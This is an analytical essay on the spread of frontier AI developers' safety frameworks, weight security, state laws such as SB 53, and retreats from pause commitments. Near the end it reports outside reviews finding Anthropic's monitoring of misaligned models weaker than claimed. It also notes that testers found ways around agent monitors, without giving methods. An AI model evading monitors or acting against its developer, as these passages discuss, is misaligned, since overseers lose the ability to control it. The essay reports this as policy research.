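Convergence makes it harder to tell whether a practice works, because once all 20 developers run the same test, none is left without it for comparison. Waiting to see whether disasters happen doesn't help much either. Suppose each developer has a 1 percent chance of a disaster every year, and a shared practice halves this if it works. The chance that all 20 go five years without a disaster is then 61 percent if the practice works and 37 percent if it is useless. Someone who began by thinking the two equally likely should be only 62 percent confident in the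 practice after five years without a disaster. Near misses are more frequent and would provide better evidence, but developers usually learn of them first and often decide which ones to report.

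## What AI developers have adopted, kept and dropped

Safety frameworks are better documented than most corporate practices because developers publish them and date their revisions. The record begins on September 19, 2023, the earliest date in the changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

### Who has published a framework

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies each pledged to publish a framework for managing severe risks from their models. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists the companies, which include Amazon and the Chinese developer Zhipu. The UK government added more companies to its official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), on February 7, 2025. MLex (2025) identified the additions as Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI.

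| Date | Companies that had pledged to publish | Frameworks in METR's comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 0 | 1 |
| August 2024 | 16 | 3 |
| December 2025 | 20 | 12 |

All twelve companies that had published safety policies by December 2025 were among the twenty signatories, so 60 percent had kept the promise. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories that had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. Of the other two, IBM had only summarized its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

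The newest count, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), grades only nine leading developers, on evidence up to June 3, 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had frameworks, but DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) did not. Adding DeepSeek and Alibaba, which never signed at Seoul, to the twenty signatories gives 22 companies, 12 of which are known to have a framework.

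Twelve companies adopted the practice in 27 months. With average coefficients, the Bass model predicts that imitation would have produced about two adopters among 20 companies in that time. The pledge more likely caused most of the increase, because it gave many companies the same reason to publish at once.

The holdouts include every Chinese company on either list. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that Chinese developers' promises closely resembled the Seoul pledge, with similar language about testing for severe threats and being open about what models can do. But DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai have not turned their pledge into policies of their own. An expert who graded companies for the Future of Life Institute dismissed such commitments as "generic and used only as a reference". Signing a shared text is easier than writing a framework, which requires a company to specify which of its managers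 will do what.

Nationality can't be the whole explanation, since Mistral is French and subject to European law. Mistral and the Chinese developers also publish many of their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Much of a typical framework concerns keeping weights secret and controlling how customers use the model, which a company can't do once anyone can download it.

### What the frameworks have in common

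METR checked the twelve frameworks for nine elements.

| Element | Frameworks that include it |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 |
| Accountability, such as oversight by a board | 12 |
| A process for updating the framework | 12 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds that call for new safeguards | 9 |
| A schedule for evaluations | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
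| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests designed to draw out a model's full abilities | 7 |

Six companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42) have all nine elements. Amazon has eight, Magic seven, xAI six, Naver and Nvidia five, and Cohere four. The policies are all of one type, which some companies have adopted more fully than others. If later policies had split into distinct types, that would have counted against the theory. Nvidia and Cohere, which have two of the thinnest frameworks, also differ in emphasis, focusing on risks in particular uses of AI as well as on catastrophes.

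There is less agreement on the content than on the headings. *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, an Oxford comparison of five of the most established frameworks with international risk standards, found that the frameworks shared an outline of critical risks, thresholds, evaluations, and rules for mitigation and release. They often left out the reasoning that risk standards require, such as what counts as a risk, why a threshold is set where it is, and how a test result translates into the likelihood and severity of harm. Most also did not address whether the people responsible would have enough staff and money. Several, however, included testing by outsiders and channels for reporting serious incidents, which the general standards mostly lack.

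All twelve frameworks include accountability, but the Future of Life Institute found wide differences in who can stop a release.

| Developer | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer. The board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve if a comparison with competitors plays a major role |
| OpenAI | Senior leaders, who can reject the advice of an internal safety group. A board committee oversees them |
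| Google DeepMind | An "appropriate governance function", with no named role |
| Meta | The Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk |
| xAI | Nobody in particular |

Some of this variety is reasonable, since Google has many other products and an existing corporate hierarchy, while Anthropic's main business is its models. But a board whose approval is required restrains a company more than a safety group whose advice leaders can reject, though both appear under the same heading.

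Thresholds vary in the same way. Most are described in words, such as meaningful help to a novice who wants to make a biological weapon. xAI uses numbers but does not tie them to particular safeguards. Its definition of a catastrophic event does look copied. xAI sets the threshold at more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage, and according to CSIS, early versions of US state bills used the same two figures. Arbitrary details like these are a better sign of copying than shared headings.

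Developers have not copied their peers' best practices. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* reported in late 2025 that a company that adopted every leading practice in use at other companies would score 54 percent on its criteria, three times the median. The criteria are one team's view of what matters, and a developer may have good reasons to reject some of them. Still, a threefold gap would be surprising if companies routinely adopted their peers' strongest provisions.

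### Protecting model weights

AI developers have adopted corporate security norms most directly in protecting model weights. Anyone who copies the weights can remove the model's safeguards, and the developer can no longer enforce its rules about who may use it. All of the twelve frameworks except Naver's have a section on weight security.

Several developers rate their defenses on a scale from RAND, a US research institute. The scale runs from security level 1 to 5, based on how capable an attacker the defenses should stop. According to the Future of Life Institute, Google DeepMind's framework assigns a security level to each dangerous AI ability.

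| If a model could | Google DeepMind recommends at least |
|---|---|
| Help people substantially with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or harmful manipulation | Level 2 |
| Greatly speed up AI research | Level 3 |
| Automate AI research | Level 4 |

The RAND scale gives managers a recognized vocabulary and a way to compare goals, as ISO/IEC 27001 does for other companies. But Google DeepMind adopts only RAND's goals and principles, not the concrete measures that RAND lists for each level. Auditors also don't certify companies against the levels, so customers can't ask for a certificate.

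Level 5, the top of the scale, is meant to stop the highest-priority operations of the most capable states, and it may be out of reach. Anthropic (2026), explaining a change to its policy, quoted RAND's judgment that this level is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community. Anthropic put a lower tier of safeguards into effect in May 2025, at what it called a reasonable cost. For the higher tiers, its current roadmap sets a goal of "moonshot" research projects in information security, which the company describes as a public target and not a hard commitment.

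Weight security probably spread so widely because it also protects developers' revenue. A stolen model is a commercial loss as well as a danger to the public, so a developer has a reason to secure its weights whatever its peers do. But a company will only spend enough to protect its own revenue from thieves, and most of the harm from a stolen model that can plan cyberattacks would fall on other people, as with the spam that companies had little reason to clean up. Stopping a foreign intelligence service would take more security than commercial interest justifies, so institutional pressure would have to provide the additional motivation.

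Lawmakers and regulators have also adopted the norm. The EU's code of practice asks developers to name the kinds of attacker their security should stop, and to protect unreleased weights against insiders as well as outsiders. CSIS compared nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes, and only a proposal that Anthropic had written for legislators lacked security measures. CSIS found this surprising, given how valuable the weights are to developers.

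### From voluntary practice to law

Twelve companies had published safety frameworks before any US law required one, and lawmakers then wrote the practice into law. This is the reverse of the order in the usual account of coercive pressure, in which the state makes a rule and companies conform to it.

CSIS found that the state bills closest to existing industry practice became law, and that the heaviest ones failed.

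| Measure | Status | Outside evaluation | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in September 2024 | Included duties for auditors | Required a way to shut a model down |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Optional, but developers must disclose whether they used it | None |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025 | Optional, after opposition to a requirement | Lawmakers removed a ban on releasing high-risk models |
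| Illinois SB 315 | Approved in 2026 | Required | No shutdown duty |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary way to meet duties in the EU's AI Act | Required, with exceptions | Signatories decide on release by whether the risk is acceptable |

California's SB 53 is the clearest example of a binding rule now in effect. Its main duties began on January 1, 2026, while some provisions start later (National Law Review, *California's SB 53*, 2026). A large developer must write, publish and comply with a framework that covers thresholds, mitigation and release decisions, but the law leaves most of the framework's content to the developer.

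Companies helped shape this outcome. Meta lobbied against SB 1047 and opposed the RAISE Act through several industry groups, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025). Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and, in *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025), praised the law for giving developers flexibility in how they carry out their safety measures. Oliver would call both responses manipulation because each company tried to shape a rule before having to obey it, although Anthropic was arguing for a rule it already met.

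Illinois is an exception because it required outside evaluation after California and New York had dropped the idea. But by 2026 some leading developers were already inviting outside reviewers, so even this requirement departed less from existing practice than it would have two years earlier.

The laws also share details that suggest legislatures copied from one another. SB 53, the Illinois law and a Massachusetts bill all give developers 15 days to report most incidents and 24 hours if lives are in danger. SB 53, the final RAISE Act and the Massachusetts bill all apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations by companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million. The computing threshold comes from a 2023 order by President Biden. CSIS describes a "lock-in effect" in which New York and Massachusetts quickly moved towards California's version once the state had settled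 on one that industry would accept.

CSIS attributes much of the wider convergence to people who were involved in more than one of the texts. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047 and then chaired a working group on the EU code. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, was vice chair of another of the code's groups and co-wrote the report that California's governor commissioned after vetoing SB 1047. The same companies and many of the same campaign groups commented on each text. DiMaggio and Powell called this channel normative pressure, though here it operated through the drafting of laws, and the few people involved also had good arguments they could repeat in each place.

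A federal order in December 2025 set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. But a draft federal bill that two members of Congress released in June 2026 uses the same core requirements as the state laws, and would block states from regulating AI development for three years. If Congress passes the bill, federal law would require the practice in place of the state laws that first did.

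### The retreat from pausing

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. On February 24, 2026, version 3.0 dropped this commitment. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

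Anthropic gave three reasons. First, the thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. A laboratory trial meant to settle the question took so long that stronger models existed by the time it ended. Second, governments had moved slowly and now cared more about competitiveness. Third, one company might be unable to meet the requirements at the higher levels alone. Semafor reported that an executive had told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

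The thresholds are ambiguous, but that is a better reason to rewrite them than to give up the pause. Anthropic could answer that if nobody can tell when a threshold has been crossed, a promise to pause there will either never take effect or take effect arbitrarily. Its other two reasons concern what others will do, not how dangerous the models are, which is what one would expect if competition erodes restraint.

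The blogger thezvi reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought the change broke its commitments, and that some asked why anyone else should make commitments if Anthropic couldn't keep its own.

By June 2026, the Future of Life Institute judged that four developers had weakened or voided pledges to pause.

| Developer | Date of the relevant framework | Position on pausing, according to the institute and its reviewers |
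|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | April 15, 2025 | May adjust its requirements in response to competitors |
| Anthropic | February 24, 2026 | Replaced a unilateral pause with one it will consider, depending on competitors |
| Meta | April 7, 2026 | Weakened its earlier pledge |
| Google DeepMind | April 17, 2026 | "Effectively voided" its earlier pledge |

OpenAI made this change ten months before Anthropic, which invented the pledge. OpenAI's clause allows it to relax its safeguards because of what rivals release only if it says so publicly, the overall risk of severe harm does not increase, and its safeguards remain more protective than theirs.

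Meta and Google DeepMind are more plausible imitators of Anthropic. Their new versions came out six weeks and seven and a half weeks after Anthropic's. In December 2025, METR still counted both among the companies with conditions for halting development, and Meta said in its framework at the time that it would stop development if it could not mitigate a critical risk. But a company that publishes a long policy in April has probably been drafting it since before February. The institute also notes that developers were revising their frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and Europe approached.

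SB 53 could be a reason to promise less. It obliges developers to comply with the frameworks they publish, so a bold promise that used to risk only a developer's reputation now carries legal risk. The law had been in force for eight weeks when Anthropic removed its pledge. But this explanation fits Anthropic poorly, because the company had already written a separate document for complying with SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. It might fit other developers better.

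Eight companies had frameworks with conditions for halting development, and four of them are known to have weakened those conditions. The institute did not grade the other four: Magic, G42, Microsoft and Nvidia.

Developers still support the option of pausing but have given up the idea of going first. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development within days of each other, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support a pause. All of them made this conditional on other well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stopping at the same time on terms everyone can verify. In Granovetter's terms, no developer has a threshold of zero, so they may all keep going unless someone outside the group, most likely a government, gets them to pause together.

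### What stands behind the documents

A framework on a company's website reveals little about its daily work, just as a count of security technologies revealed little about how well a hospital was protected. Before these frameworks existed, research had already found a gap between how AI companies described their work and the work itself. *Artificial Concepts of Artificial Intelligence* (Winecoff and Watkins, 2022) drew on interviews with 23 entrepreneurs at 20 early-stage American startups. Many of them valued careful science and privately disdained the term "AI", which one called "just a buzz word". They used it anyway because investors and clients expected it and often couldn't judge the technical work.

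This was an unusual kind of decoupling, because the companies' practice was often more careful than their advertising. The pressure came from people with money and little technical knowledge, and the founders' professional standards affected how they worked more than what they told outsiders. The companies were small, and many were in healthcare and business analytics, so the study is a guide to how such pressure works but not to how frontier developers behave now.

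For frontier developers, the best evidence comes from outside reviews. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the danger that Anthropic's models might act against the company, which published the report in October 2025 with a review by METR. Version 3.0 of the policy dropped a limit, but it also required risk reports every three to six months and outside review in some circumstances. The practice has spread a little. Google, Meta and OpenAI took part with Anthropic in the exercise covered by METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

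The reviews have had some effect on what a developer publishes. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated AI research. METR then updated its review to reflect changes it expected Anthropic to make to the report.

The October 2026 review was more critical of the substance. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of July. But they thought this was mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and gave less credit to safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker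 than the public evidence suggested. Testers, including METR (2026), have also found ways around the systems developers use to monitor their own AI agents.

If that judgment is right, the safeguards described in the report were not what kept the risk low. Anthropic may still have built them in earnest and found the problem hard. From outside, that would look the same as building them for show until a more capable model tested them.

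The terms of access also limit what reviewers can establish. For the October review, Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. In November, METR had much deeper access. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could speed up other developers. The redactions would fit decoupling, but they fit the protection of real trade secrets just as well.

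The November work also raised a question about thresholds. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold in July. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) records that the company had updated this threshold and the one for novel biological and chemical weapons since its previous report. Anthropic has also been revising its policy more often. METR's *Published company policies* shows four versions between September 2023 and May 2025, and five between February and July 2026. The count alone doesn't show whether the company is learning quickly or its standard is weakening.

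In April 2026, two months after dropping its pledge to pause, Anthropic still declined to release its Mythos model to the public because the model was so good at finding software flaws. It gave access to a limited set of vetted organizations instead. CSIS points out that no authority could have compelled this. A written limit is neither necessary nor sufficient for a developer to hold back a model. Anthropic's restraint rested on its own judgment, which its next executives may not share.

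### The predictions against the record

| Prediction | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| New frameworks take one form | Borne out | Six of twelve have all nine common elements, and the rest have parts of the same set |
| Headings converge before numbers | Borne out | All have accountability, but thresholds and decision-makers differ |
| Developers adopt the strongest provisions, whoever wrote them | Refuted, up to late 2025 | The median score was a third of what peers' best practices would earn |
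| Tests spread sooner than limits on release | Refuted for written policies | Nine frameworks had a schedule for evaluations and nine had conditions for halting deployment |
| Limits spread only where they have allies | Partly borne out | They failed to become law in California and New York even with lawmakers behind them |
| Other developers drop a commitment after a leader does | Partly borne out | Meta and Google DeepMind came after Anthropic, but OpenAI came before it |
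| The gap between promise and practice is widest for protection against theft | Untested | Outsiders can't yet compare developers' weight security with their promises |
| Developers adopt a test after hiring from a company that uses it | Untested | Nobody has matched hiring records to the dates of tests |
| Sales to federal agencies make developers alike in documenting neutrality | Untested | Nobody has compared developers by how much they sell to the government |
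| Developers adopt outside testing when customers ask for it | Untested | The record doesn't link testing to customers |
| After an incident, the developer's policy turns out to have promised the missing safeguard | Untested | It would take a review of many incidents |

The prediction about tests and limits failed because it was based on the assumption that limits on release are burdensome. A conditional limit doesn't restrict a developer until a model comes near the threshold, while testing needs staff and computing power from the start. Developers therefore adopted written limits as widely as tests, then began to weaken them as models approached the thresholds. A better prediction would be about which commitments developers keep once those commitments restrict them.

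The retreat on pausing does not clearly favor any single explanation. Anthropic gives rivals and the political climate among its main reasons, which supports the view that competition wears down restraint. But a company explaining a decision afterward may leave things out, and blaming competitors is more comfortable than admitting a loss of interest. Imitation explains the policy changes at Meta and Google DeepMind about as well as shared competition does. To tell imitation from competition, researchers would need to know when each company began drafting its new policy.

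Researchers can still test how much the White House accord influences companies that did not sign it if they record now which of those companies have an outside auditor and an independent board committee. Two of them, Microsoft and Amazon, sell heavily to the federal government, so changes at Mistral or Cohere would be stronger evidence of the accord's influence.
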